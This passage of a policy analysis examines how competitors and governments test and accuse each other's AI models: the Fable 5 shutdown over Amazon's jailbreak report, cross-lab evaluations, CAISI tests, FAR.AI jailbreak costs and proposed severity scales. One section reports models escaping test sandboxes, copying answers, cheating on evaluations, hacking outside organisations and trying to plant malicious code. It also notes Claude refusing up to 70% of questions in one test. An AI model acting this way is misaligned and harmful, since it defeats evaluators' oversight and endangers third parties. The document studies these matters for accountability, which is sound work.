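Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss those conversations. This is consistent with Politico's report that officials had asked for its feedback, but does not confirm it. If officials did ask, Amazon was answering a question, which looks even less like an attack on a competitor.

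The company followed part of the custom of coordinated disclosure by telling Anthropic about the bypass. It then went to the government within two days of the model's release. The usual 90-day wait applies to publication, and the company spoke to officials in private, which gave attackers no help. Someone who sincerely believed the bypass was dangerous might have done the same.

It is also unclear whether Amazon exaggerated. It reportedly told officials that its researchers had used Fable to get information that could help a cyberattack, which was true. The phrase "national security threat" appears in accounts of what the government told Anthropic, so if anyone overstated the danger, it may have been the officials.

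Senator Mark Warner questioned the government's motives rather than Amazon's. CyberScoop reported him as saying that the administration had weakened other export controls and was openly hostile to Anthropic, and that this raised doubts about whether national security was the real reason. Sacks denied any link to the earlier dispute with the Defense Department. A government that is hostile to a company is quicker to punish it, which makes false accusations against that company more attractive to any accuser. It can also respond to a modest, honest finding with a severe penalty that the accuser never wanted.

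Later disclosures have not changed this assessment. In its account of 30 June, Anthropic named Amazon among the partners that helped it review the evidence, and accused nobody of bad faith. Its listing prospectus presented the shutdown as a risk from the government, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). But Anthropic had obvious reasons not to criticize Amazon, which could invest another $20 billion in it, so the lack of an accusation does not show that Amazon acted in good faith.

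### How access returned

Anthropic's senior engineers were in Washington by Sunday, 14 June, but the talks reached an impasse two days later. On 26 June the government let a first group of organisations use Mythos again. The group included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day.

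The fix was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to the less capable Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Moussouris had written that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. If Anthropic's figure is right, she was too pessimistic about whether it could be fixed. She was correct that defenders would be affected, and in a later post she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that got in their way.

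The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers considered them "extraordinarily strong". That assessment covers the safeguards as a whole and does not settle whether Amazon's finding justified the order.

Beyond repairing the bypass, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to models that are significantly more capable in areas that affect national security, along with their safeguards. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and to supply staff and computing power for joint research. It agreed to work towards a common testing standard for the industry. It began drafting what became the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and opened a new channel for researchers who find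 jailbreaks.

Some of these commitments continued work that Anthropic was already doing with the government, and they may make its models safer. They will also cost Anthropic money and perhaps delay each release. As with company B's medical audits, any competitor that avoided the same burden would gain an advantage. Anthropic asked for regulation that applies equally to all the leading developers.

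### The five stages of the flag

Little of the claim's detail reached Anthropic. The 1 p.m. call mentioned a national security threat without describing it, according to the source at Anthropic, and the company says the written order gave no details either. Anthropic could respond to the substance only because it had Amazon's report, and even then it had to guess that this was the report officials had in mind. A competitor trying to harm Anthropic would have had no reason to share such a report with it.

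Anthropic says that officials gave it only verbal evidence before the order. A White House official said that officials had privately run Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt they had "proof". The NSA had roughly a day at most to check the findings, and it isn't public what it checked. Proof that the bypass worked would not have established how much it added to what attackers could already do with other models.

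Ninety minutes is very little time to reply, even for a hurried disclosure. Security professionals criticised CTS Labs for giving AMD only 24 hours. A short deadline can be right when attackers might use a flaw the same night, but then the accused company needs to know immediately what the flaw is.

Senior political officials made the decision. Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House cyber director, Sean Cairncross, took part in the calls with Amodei. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whom thezvi quotes, saw no sign in the reporting that specialists at CAISI or the NSA had been involved. The White House official's remark about the NSA partly contradicts him, but it doesn't show who judged the bypass severe enough to justify withdrawing the model. There was also no agreed scale for rating its severity.

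The penalty took effect within hours and lasted about 18 days, six times as long as the model had been on sale. If the NSA only confirmed that the bypass existed, the penalty was largely interim, because nobody had yet established how dangerous the bypass was. The shutdown also affected customers. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable when it went offline, Nolan reported.

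The cost to Anthropic is harder to measure. The forecasting firm FutureSearch estimated what the company would be worth in 90 days. Its pessimistic estimate was about $627 billion during the ban and about $720 billion after it ended, while its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These are one forecaster's guesses, but they suggest the shutdown mainly made a very bad outcome more likely. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that the government could take similar action again, and that such measures could damage its reputation even if it was eventually vindicated.

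Anthropic contested the flag mainly by negotiating with the government that had imposed the penalty. A lawsuit was also possible. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because it relied on powers not designed for publicly available AI systems. But lawsuits are slow, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill for its next release may not want to sue.

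If company A had wanted to get rid of Fable and had sent officials a dishonest report about it, three fairly simple checks could have exposed the lie. Repeating the method on Fable would probably have revealed a fabrication. Giving the same tasks to other models would have revealed an exaggeration, and asking for the record of every attempt would have revealed a misleading selection of results. The second check can be quick, since Anthropic was already reporting a comparison with GPT-5.5 on the night of the order.

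Officials might reasonably have acted before finishing these checks if they thought missing a real danger would be far worse than a needless shutdown. But unless the NSA ran all three checks in the few hours it had, officials could not have known whether the report was honest, exaggerated or invented.

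## AI companies and governments testing their rivals' models

Amazon took its findings about Fable to officials in private. Other testers publish what they find about a rival's model, so outsiders can at least examine the method. A bad result can benefit different testers in different ways. A company may win its competitor's customers, while a government may want its own country's companies to lead the market. An independent organisation that ranks models gets more attention when its results are alarming, and it may also rely on the companies it ranks for money or access.

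### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results simultaneously in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of their models' external safeguards, so the results reflect the models themselves more than the products people used. Earlier in August, Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools for allegedly breaking its terms of service, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

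Each company reported some results that favoured its competitor. OpenAI found that the Claude models were best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. Anthropic found that o3 was better aligned with safety goals than its own models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*.

They also found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 put up little resistance to requests for help with planning terrorist attacks, designing bioweapons and making drugs. In a test of whether models make things up, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, which avoids errors but is of little use to the person asking. The Claude models also scored worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks.

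Most of that last gap turned out to be measurement error. OpenAI had asked the models 60 questions, each in about 20 disguised forms, such as a translation or a question about the past. An automatic grader scored the answers, and the main figure was the average for only the most harmful tenth, which magnifies the grader's mistakes. Suppose a model answers all 1,200 prompts safely, but the grader marks 5% of the answers as completely harmful. An ordinary average would fall from 100% to 95%, while the average for the worst tenth would fall to 50%.

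OpenAI's researchers read a large selection of the apparent failures and found grader errors for every model, but more for Claude. In one prompt, a landlord who despised babies, old people and people with disabilities asked what to say to prospective tenants. Claude Opus 4 told him to apply the same criteria to everyone and explained what fair housing law required. The grader counted this as a successful jailbreak. If OpenAI had wanted to make Claude look worse, it could have published the scores without checking the answers.

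Some of the remaining difference depends on whose rules define a failure. OpenAI chose the 60 questions to cover things its own policies prohibit. When a prompt asked which tactics had been most effective for promoting racism in the past, both Claude models listed segregation, propaganda and other historical examples. OpenAI counted these answers as failures, though they might be acceptable in a history lesson.

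OpenAI and Anthropic both warned against using the results to rank the models. One of the tests that Claude did well on used prompts that people had written to attack OpenAI's models, so it targeted weaknesses that Claude might not share. Anthropic admitted that its testing set-up might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, especially in tasks that required external tools.

Testing each other's models gave OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to be fair. If OpenAI had exaggerated Claude's faults, Anthropic could have responded with its own tests of four OpenAI models. Because the companies published simultaneously, neither could read the other's report and then release a harsher one, or get a week of headlines about only its competitor's problems.

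But companies that can hurt each other also have a reason to go easy on each other, and readers can't tell from two polite reports whether the companies were being fair or lenient. The stakes were also fairly low for OpenAI, which had launched GPT-5 before the results came out. The exercise is therefore weak evidence of how the two would behave if a report could make one of them lose a major contract.

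OpenAI and Anthropic may test each other's models again. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported talks about a new round. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). No second set of reciprocal results appears to have come out by early December.

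### The US government's tests of DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had no such arrangement with the US government. In September 2025, CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that later examined Fable's safeguards, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests and the American models with 8%. In simulations, AI agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to follow malicious instructions designed to divert them from their task.

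CAISI used DeepSeek's most secure model for both comparisons, which a tester seeking the worst result would not have chosen. The 94% is a serious finding that DeepSeek's customers had good reason to want to know. The twelvefold figure is harder to interpret because the announcement doesn't give the underlying rates. Increases from 0.1% to 1.2% and from 8% to 96% are both twelvefold, but the second would worry a customer far more.

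The Commerce Department's leadership was open about its commercial interest. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The jailbreak results support a warning about danger, but DeepSeek's lower software engineering scores do not, because a model that writes worse code is not necessarily dangerous.

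Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) criticized CAISI for not testing DeepSeek's new V3.2. The omission limits what the results show about DeepSeek's latest model, but it is poor evidence of bias, because running 19 benchmarks takes time and a tester has to stop adding models at some point.

CAISI's claim about prices was weaker. NIST announced that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", but its evidence was that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best.

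The centre has also published results that favour DeepSeek. In 2026 it found that the newer DeepSeek V4 was more cost-efficient than the most competitively priced American model on five of seven benchmarks, according to the text reproduced in *Caisi states open models lag behind the American frontier*. A tester that only wanted to damage DeepSeek would probably have left out this result.

CAISI and DeepSeek disagreed about how far V4 was behind American models. DeepSeek's own figures showed it matching models released about two months earlier, while CAISI's showed it matching one released about eight months earlier. Some of CAISI's benchmarks are secret, which prevents developers from training models on the questions but also prevents DeepSeek from checking whether the questions were fair.

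### Two ways to read Kimi K3's low score

On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and a week later CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a joint test of its hacking ability. They used a simulated attack on a company's network and ExploitBench, in which a model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had been the best at hacking among models that anyone can download. The table combines figures from NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

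| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% | 24.4% |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Step reached in the 32-step network attack | 17 | 28.5 | 11 |

A low hacking score hurts a company trying to sell a capable model, but reassures people worried about attacks. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, took Kimi's low score as a challenge to Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese AI. Chris McGuire, in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, cited the assessment as a sign that Kimi was about six months behind American models in cyberattack ability, despite Moonshot's claim that it was comparable to the best of them.

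Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, quoted a different finding from the same assessment, that Kimi's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks (Khanna, 2026). A competitor could tell customers that Kimi is inferior and regulators that it is dangerous, and support each claim with a true statement from the assessment.

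The two institutes had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the most the models could do, so the 76.2% isn't what a criminal would get from the public versions. Which product helps criminals more depends on both ability and safeguards, and the assessment did not measure how many attacks the safeguards block. Kimi completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and the best American model completed it in seven of ten. If the American model's public version blocked 99% of such attacks, it would succeed 0.7% of the time, and Kimi would succeed about 14 times as often. If it blocked only half, it would succeed 35% of the time and be more dangerous than Kimi.

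Moonshot also lets anyone download Kimi, so it can't withdraw the model the way Anthropic withdrew Fable. According to The Decoder, the AISI warned that open models with growing hacking skills create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

The institutes called their results preliminary. They could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. They also capped each network attack at 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Such a cap lowers the score of a model that needs more tokens to do the same work, even if a patient attacker would pay for them.

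The UK institute's involvement makes the result more credible, since it has less reason than the US Commerce Department to promote American companies. But political pressure can also hide bad results. Khanna wrote that CAISI had lost two leaders within a few months and had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. He also asked Lutnick to explain reports that officials had blocked CAISI from publishing some assessments. Khanna belongs to the opposing party and relied mainly on news reports, so his letter doesn't establish why any of this happened. If the reports are accurate, the results CAISI published may have been selected, which is one reason to give evaluators the right to publish without permission.

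### When models leave their test environments

In August 2026 the American security company Frontier Security reported that Kimi had escaped from a sandbox, a closed computer environment for testing. The company had been testing Kimi's defensive skills with software from the UK institute. According to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), a configuration mistake had left the sandbox connected to the internet. Kimi found the connection, downloaded the answers from the code-sharing site GitHub and read them.

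Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped from test environments in the preceding weeks and then hacked outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). Kimi did not attack anyone, but Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, argued that its behaviour was more worrying because anyone could download it, while the American models were either unreleased or running with reduced safeguards.

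Singer was right that a weakness matters more in a model that criminals can already use, but he exaggerated when he said that Kimi's lack of guardrails made it "a very good hacking model". Copying answers through an open connection takes little skill, and two governments had just found that Kimi was far worse at hacking than the leading American models.

American models have also tried to cheat. The UK institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all five tried to get around the rules of its cybersecurity tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a separate case in which agents in one of the institute's own tests acted against real people and organisations. The institute had given the agents internet access and turned off some of their safety filters. *UK AI tests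 find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the models involved included Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the worst incident was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

These incidents can't show which country's models are more likely to break out, because the models had different tasks, safeguards and opportunities. A fair comparison would put all of them in the same sandbox with the same faulty connection and count how many from each country used it.

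### What it costs to find a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, compared four American models under identical conditions in July 2026. Its AI Security Leaderboard estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into their basic elements, wrote software to recombine them, and then sent the models several hundred thousand prompts.

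FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding a universal jailbreak, an attack that worked in every field tested, cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding an attack on Grok 4.5 for hacking alone cost $24. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its method would cost more than $14,000.

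A price is more useful than an attack success rate in one respect, because it reflects how many attempts the attacker needs. If each attempt costs $2 and one in 30 produces a universal jailbreak, an attacker can expect to spend about $60. But the figure depends on FAR.AI's software. An expert who learns from each failure might spend far less, and FAR.AI found that expertise greatly increased the number of jailbreaks for some models. If the estimate includes what the developer charges for each request, a cheap model will also look less secure than an expensive one with the same safeguards. Differences in those charges could hardly explain a gap of more than 200 to one between Grok and the two strongest models.

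FAR.AI published Fable's good result four weeks after Anthropic had added a new classifier, so the result can't show whether Amazon's finding in June was serious.

FAR.AI calls itself independent and doesn't appear to sell a competing model, but its announcement doesn't disclose its funders or whether it has worked for any of the four developers. Customers should know both before relying on the ranking, since either could bias it. Neither affects whether the $58 attack works on Grok, which xAI can check itself if FAR.AI shares the prompts.

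FAR.AI also published a minimum standard for safeguards, made up entirely of defences that developers already use, and suggested that governments could require it when they buy AI. The existing use of these defences shows that the standard is achievable. It also means that the companies with the strongest defences have little to do, while their competitors have to catch up. If the defences work, competitors have good reason to adopt them, but the leading companies also have a commercial reason to support the standard.

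### The charge that safety warnings are a sales tactic

Uljan Sharka, who runs the European AI company Domyn, told VandeHei (2026), in *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*, that the two companies were deliberately lying. He believes that AI has stopped improving and that the companies train their models to behave alarmingly. He thinks they do this to support their valuations before selling shares to the public and to gain time to build something that lives up to their claims. Sharka sells AI systems that compete with theirs, so his is also an accusation between competitors.

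OpenAI and Anthropic replied that their fears were real and came from private tests of models that Sharka had never seen. This reply is weak on its own because nobody outside the companies can check it, but there is also public evidence. CAISI's measurements show the hacking ability of both American and Chinese models rising since early 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a plateau. A government institute, not an AI company, also reported agents trying to put malicious code into a real project. The institute had deliberately created permissive conditions, but that is different from faking the behaviour.

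A milder version of the charge is that the companies may believe their warnings but still choose when and how to make them for commercial reasons. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that large American companies are warning of risks just as cheaper Chinese models erode their advantage. Steve Hou, a researcher at the data company Silicon Data, said in MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* that increasingly capable open models would force the leading companies to compete on price.

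AI companies' safety warnings have cost them money, which is the best argument that the warnings aren't meant only to frighten customers away from competitors. Anthropic kept Mythos 5 from the general public and gave Fable safeguards that sometimes blocked paying customers' legitimate work. FAR.AI mentions a leading developer that delayed a launch until it could add stronger safeguards against biological and cyber misuse.

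Such costs make lying less plausible, but they don't rule out a commercial motive. A company may favour a costly rule if its competitors would suffer more, as with the medical audits that company A could pass more cheaply than B. A rule that every developer must monitor its users' conversations would cost Anthropic money, but Moonshot could not follow it once people had downloaded Kimi onto their own computers. Whether the rule was justified would depend on how much harm the monitoring prevented.

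Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027 that would operate without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. These companies know a great deal about the risks, as McDonnell & Miller's engineers knew about boilers. The body would need a rule barring people from deciding questions about a competitor's model, or it could repeat the mistake that ruined Hydrolevel.

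### The House report on Chinese models

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese AI models in the American economy. It covers low prices, lost market share, copying and cyberattacks together, and its foreword begins with a foreign technology that arrives "at a price American competitors cannot match". Readers can separate the commercial claims from the security claims by asking which would still matter if an American company sold the same model at the same price.

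The warning about cyberattacks would apply equally to an American model that people could download. The committees report that Zhipu's newest model can build complete exploits by itself, and that anyone can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Both would be just as dangerous in an American model. The complaint that American companies struggle to match Chinese prices would not apply, because it concerns those companies' sales.

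Some claims depend on the developer being Chinese but still concern security. The committees worry that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. This could be true, but Zhipu can't refute it by passing a test, so a recipient would need other evidence, such as a hidden behaviour that somebody had found.

Other claims are both commercial and about security. The committees compare Chinese AI to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. A low price matters to security because it leads more companies to depend on a product, so a flaw found later does more damage and costs more to remove.

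A different accusation is that Chinese developers trained their models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of this, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and has an obvious commercial interest in stopping it. If the accusation is true, Anthropic has a serious grievance, but a copied model isn't necessarily more dangerous to its users than an original one.

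The committees claim that Zhipu's model was about as good at building exploits as Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview, citing a test by an American AI developer that the foreword doesn't name. That developer competes with Zhipu. NIST supported part of the claim by identifying the model as the most capable downloadable model so far at hacking. Because that ranking covers only downloadable models, it doesn't establish that Zhipu's model matched Mythos Preview. CAISI could settle the question by giving both models the same tasks.

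The report also describes attacks on South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model. This is evidence that criminals find such models useful, but they have used American models too. Anthropic reported in 2025 that someone had used its model Claude to steal data and extort money. The committees would need to compare how often criminals succeed with Chinese and American models to conclude that the Chinese ones are the greater danger.

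The report's first group of recommendations is called "Build the American Alternative". A cheap American model that companies could download would reduce their dependence on China and help American developers win back customers. It would do much less about cyberattacks, because criminals could download it too.

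## Evidence standards for accusations about AI safety

A marketplace that receives one competitor's report about another's model can ask for seven kinds of evidence before it acts. Each kind makes a particular form of cheating harder.

| Requirement | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the model, its settings and its filters | Testing an old version, or a bare model that customers never use |
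| Complete transcripts, including any instructions before the conversation | Cutting out the words that provoked an answer, or leaving out the safe answers |
| The number of attempts, and the rule for when to stop | Retrying until the model fails |
| The same test on comparable models | Presenting a weakness of every model as B's own |
| The judge's error rates on a sample of these answers | Counting careful refusals as dangerous advice |
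| Independent reproduction | Inventing the answers |
| The accuser's interests | Passing off a competitor's report as a neutral one |

A doctor who sees one dangerous answer at work could never supply all this evidence, and a marketplace that required it would lose her report. The marketplace can instead ask accusers only for what they alone know: which version they used, what they typed, how often they tried and who pays them. The doctor can answer these questions in five minutes. The marketplace, or a tester it hires, can then run the comparison, check the judge and try to reproduce the result. A company with its own test laboratory can do more of this work itself, but someone outside the company still has to repeat it.

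Knowing the accuser's interests helps the marketplace decide how much checking a report needs. Once an independent tester has obtained the same answers from B's model, those interests should not affect the decision whether to restrict the model.

The marketplace can't tell whether a set of transcripts is complete just by reading them. If A tested the model through B's own service, B's records will show how many requests A sent. If A sent 1,000 requests but submitted only 40 transcripts, the marketplace would have good reason to ask for the other 960. If A downloaded the model, B has no such records, so the marketplace could also make A certify that it has included the unfavourable results, as the FDA requires of drug companies that file petitions. Leaving any out would then make the certification false, which is much easier to prove than a misleading impression.

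Reproducing a rare failure takes many attempts. Suppose B's model gives a dangerous answer four times in 1,000. A reviewer who asks 20 times has a 92% chance of seeing no dangerous answers, and would need about 750 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But if A had claimed that the model fails half the time, 20 safe answers would refute the claim, because a model that unreliable would have about a one in a million chance of giving them. The marketplace should therefore require a company like A to state a failure rate, even a rough one.

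A failed reproduction is weak evidence of fraud. Maple and colleagues could not always match the success rates previously published for the jailbreaks in the MLCommons benchmark, partly because studies define success differently. Some of the jailbreaks were also several years old, and newer models may resist them better.

The comparison with other models matters because every model has some jailbreak. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of safeguards can stop every hostile prompt. If someone has jailbroken B's model, then someone has jailbroken A's too, or soon will. A useful accusation includes how hard the jailbreak was to find and how B's competitors did under the same attack, as FAR.AI's leaderboard does. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, an AI security company's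 public record of safety tests, gives the chance of a break "within one attempt" for 54 models, so readers know what the percentages mean.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Evidence that a jailbreak works does not establish how much harm it makes possible. The officials who restricted Fable 5 had no agreed way to rate that harm. In early July 2026 Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale for this purpose, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each to be several times as serious as the one below.

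Graders score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Output that mixes good and useless results scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to sort them.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
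- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, once the attacker knows it.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. One that is already public gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. Graders may raise this level, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

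Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers take over servers. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. The jailbreak would have scored zero for breadth if it found only that flaw, but graders could have raised the level because a new, critical flaw in such common software is dangerous by itself. The same finding from a jailbroken model today is rated CJS-0 because every scanner already detects the flaw.

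A severity level needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison. Without them, a dishonest accuser could compare a competitor's model with tools from two years ago, and the competitor could reply by comparing it with a model that hardly anyone can get.

Another problem with the discoverability axis is that an accuser can raise the score by publishing the jailbreak. If A posts its method online, attackers can find it immediately, so the severity really does increase, but A caused the increase. The marketplace should judge B by the score from before A's post.

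The scale covers only cyberattacks and measures what an attacker gains, so it would not help with A's report about painkillers. The patient is not attacking anyone and may not know the answer is wrong.

Anthropic invited criticism of the draft. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) supported the scale and called for other developers to join the work and extend it to other catastrophic risks. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system modelled on CVSS (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The Forum's system grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond closely to three of the four CJS axes.

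### Whether the accused should write the scale

Anthropic published the draft less than a month after the government restricted Fable 5, and one of the draft's rules closely matches the company's defence. Anthropic had argued that other models could do everything Amazon's researchers got Fable to do. If so, the jailbreak produced no capability gain and would be rated CJS-0 under the draft.

The rule makes sense when a government is deciding whether to restrict one model, since attackers could use another. It works less well for the industry as a whole. If three companies release models that write the same dangerous code, each can point to the other two, and under the rule none of the models counts as adding risk.

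Amazon, whose report led to the shutdown, also worked on the scale, so the accused did not write it alone. But Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop AI models that people will try to jailbreak, so they share an interest in low scores. The ban on lowering a provisional level partly counters that interest, but a developer that wants a low level can still give low scores on the four axes.

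Who does the scoring may therefore matter more than who wrote the rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models, often by unpublished criteria, and like to boast of withstanding outside tests. Both authors look for jailbreaks, so they could gain from more generous grading. Their argument is still sound, because a company that grades its own failures plainly has a reason to understate them.

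The newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that an independent organisation should own the scale and favours OWASP, a software security group developing a broader system called AIVSS. The newsletter's author is a founding member of AIVSS, as are people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Moving the scale to OWASP would therefore reduce these companies' influence but not remove it.

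The same objection would apply to the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are modelling it on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator. A government agency oversees FINRA and can overrule it, but the AI companies plan a body without government oversight.

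Two decades of CVSS suggest that even a well-run scale can mislead people. For years, US federal agencies set their deadlines for software repairs by CVSS score. According to Resilient Cyber, the government has since switched to a decision procedure that also considers whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether attackers can reach the affected machine. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing repairs by CVSS score alone no better than choosing at random. The four CJS axes similarly do not distinguish a jailbreak in a chatbot that answers customers' questions from one in an AI agent that can change a company's live systems, which is much more dangerous.

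Scores can also be inflated or inconsistent. The curl bug was first scored 9.8 because the scorers assumed the worst about missing details, and its score later fell to 3.3. In the MLCommons project, nine reviewers largely agreed on whether an answer was unsafe, with a reliability of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. They agreed much less on the two ratings behind that verdict, which were whether the answer treated the harm as acceptable (0.54) and how much practical help it gave (0.63). CJS graders make four such ratings and add them up. A recipient should therefore ask for all four scores and the reasons for them, and have a second person score the jailbreak without seeing the first result.

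An accuser can also shop for a scale. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug bounty programme for AI models, gives a score from 0 to 10, of which up to four points depend on how widely the jailbreak works:

10 × (0.25 × share of developers affected + 0.15 × share of models affected)

0DIN gives up to four points for reach and up to six for how well the jailbreak works across subjects and how dangerous the answers are. A jailbreak that works on one model from each of five developers gets all four points for reach. On Anthropic's CJS scale, the same jailbreak could score zero because four other models give the same help. Both scales are valid because 0DIN measures how much of the industry has the weakness, while Anthropic measures how much one model adds to the danger.

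The choice of comparison models also affects the score under the 0DIN formula. If A applies the formula itself and tests only B's model, both shares are 100% and B gets four points. If A tests five developers' models and only B's fails, both shares are 20% and B gets 0.8 points.

### Proof and secrecy

The best proof of a jailbreak is the jailbreak itself. If the accuser publishes it, criminals can use it until the developer finds a fix, or indefinitely if they have already downloaded the model. If the accuser keeps it secret, the developer can't find out whether the accuser tested the current version, misread careful refusals or made up the claim.

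Much of this conflict disappears if A gives the full evidence to B and the marketplace, and only a summary to the public. B needs the jailbreak to fix its model and has little reason to misuse it. But B could quietly block A's exact prompts and then tell the marketplace that they had never worked. A should therefore send the evidence to both at the same time, and the marketplace should run the prompts before B can change anything.

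A can also publish a cryptographic hash of its evidence, a short code that anyone can recompute from the file and that changes if even one letter of the file changes. This would prove that A did not alter the evidence after B replied, but not that the transcripts were genuine.

Sometimes the accused company itself keeps the evidence confidential. Anthropic and OpenAI both pay researchers for jailbreaks that could help with biological or chemical weapons, but only if the researchers sign a confidentiality agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it consents to disclosure. A researcher who thinks the company has underrated a finding may be unable to show a regulator the evidence. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 requires no such agreement. Researchers may publish once they have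 coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected developers.

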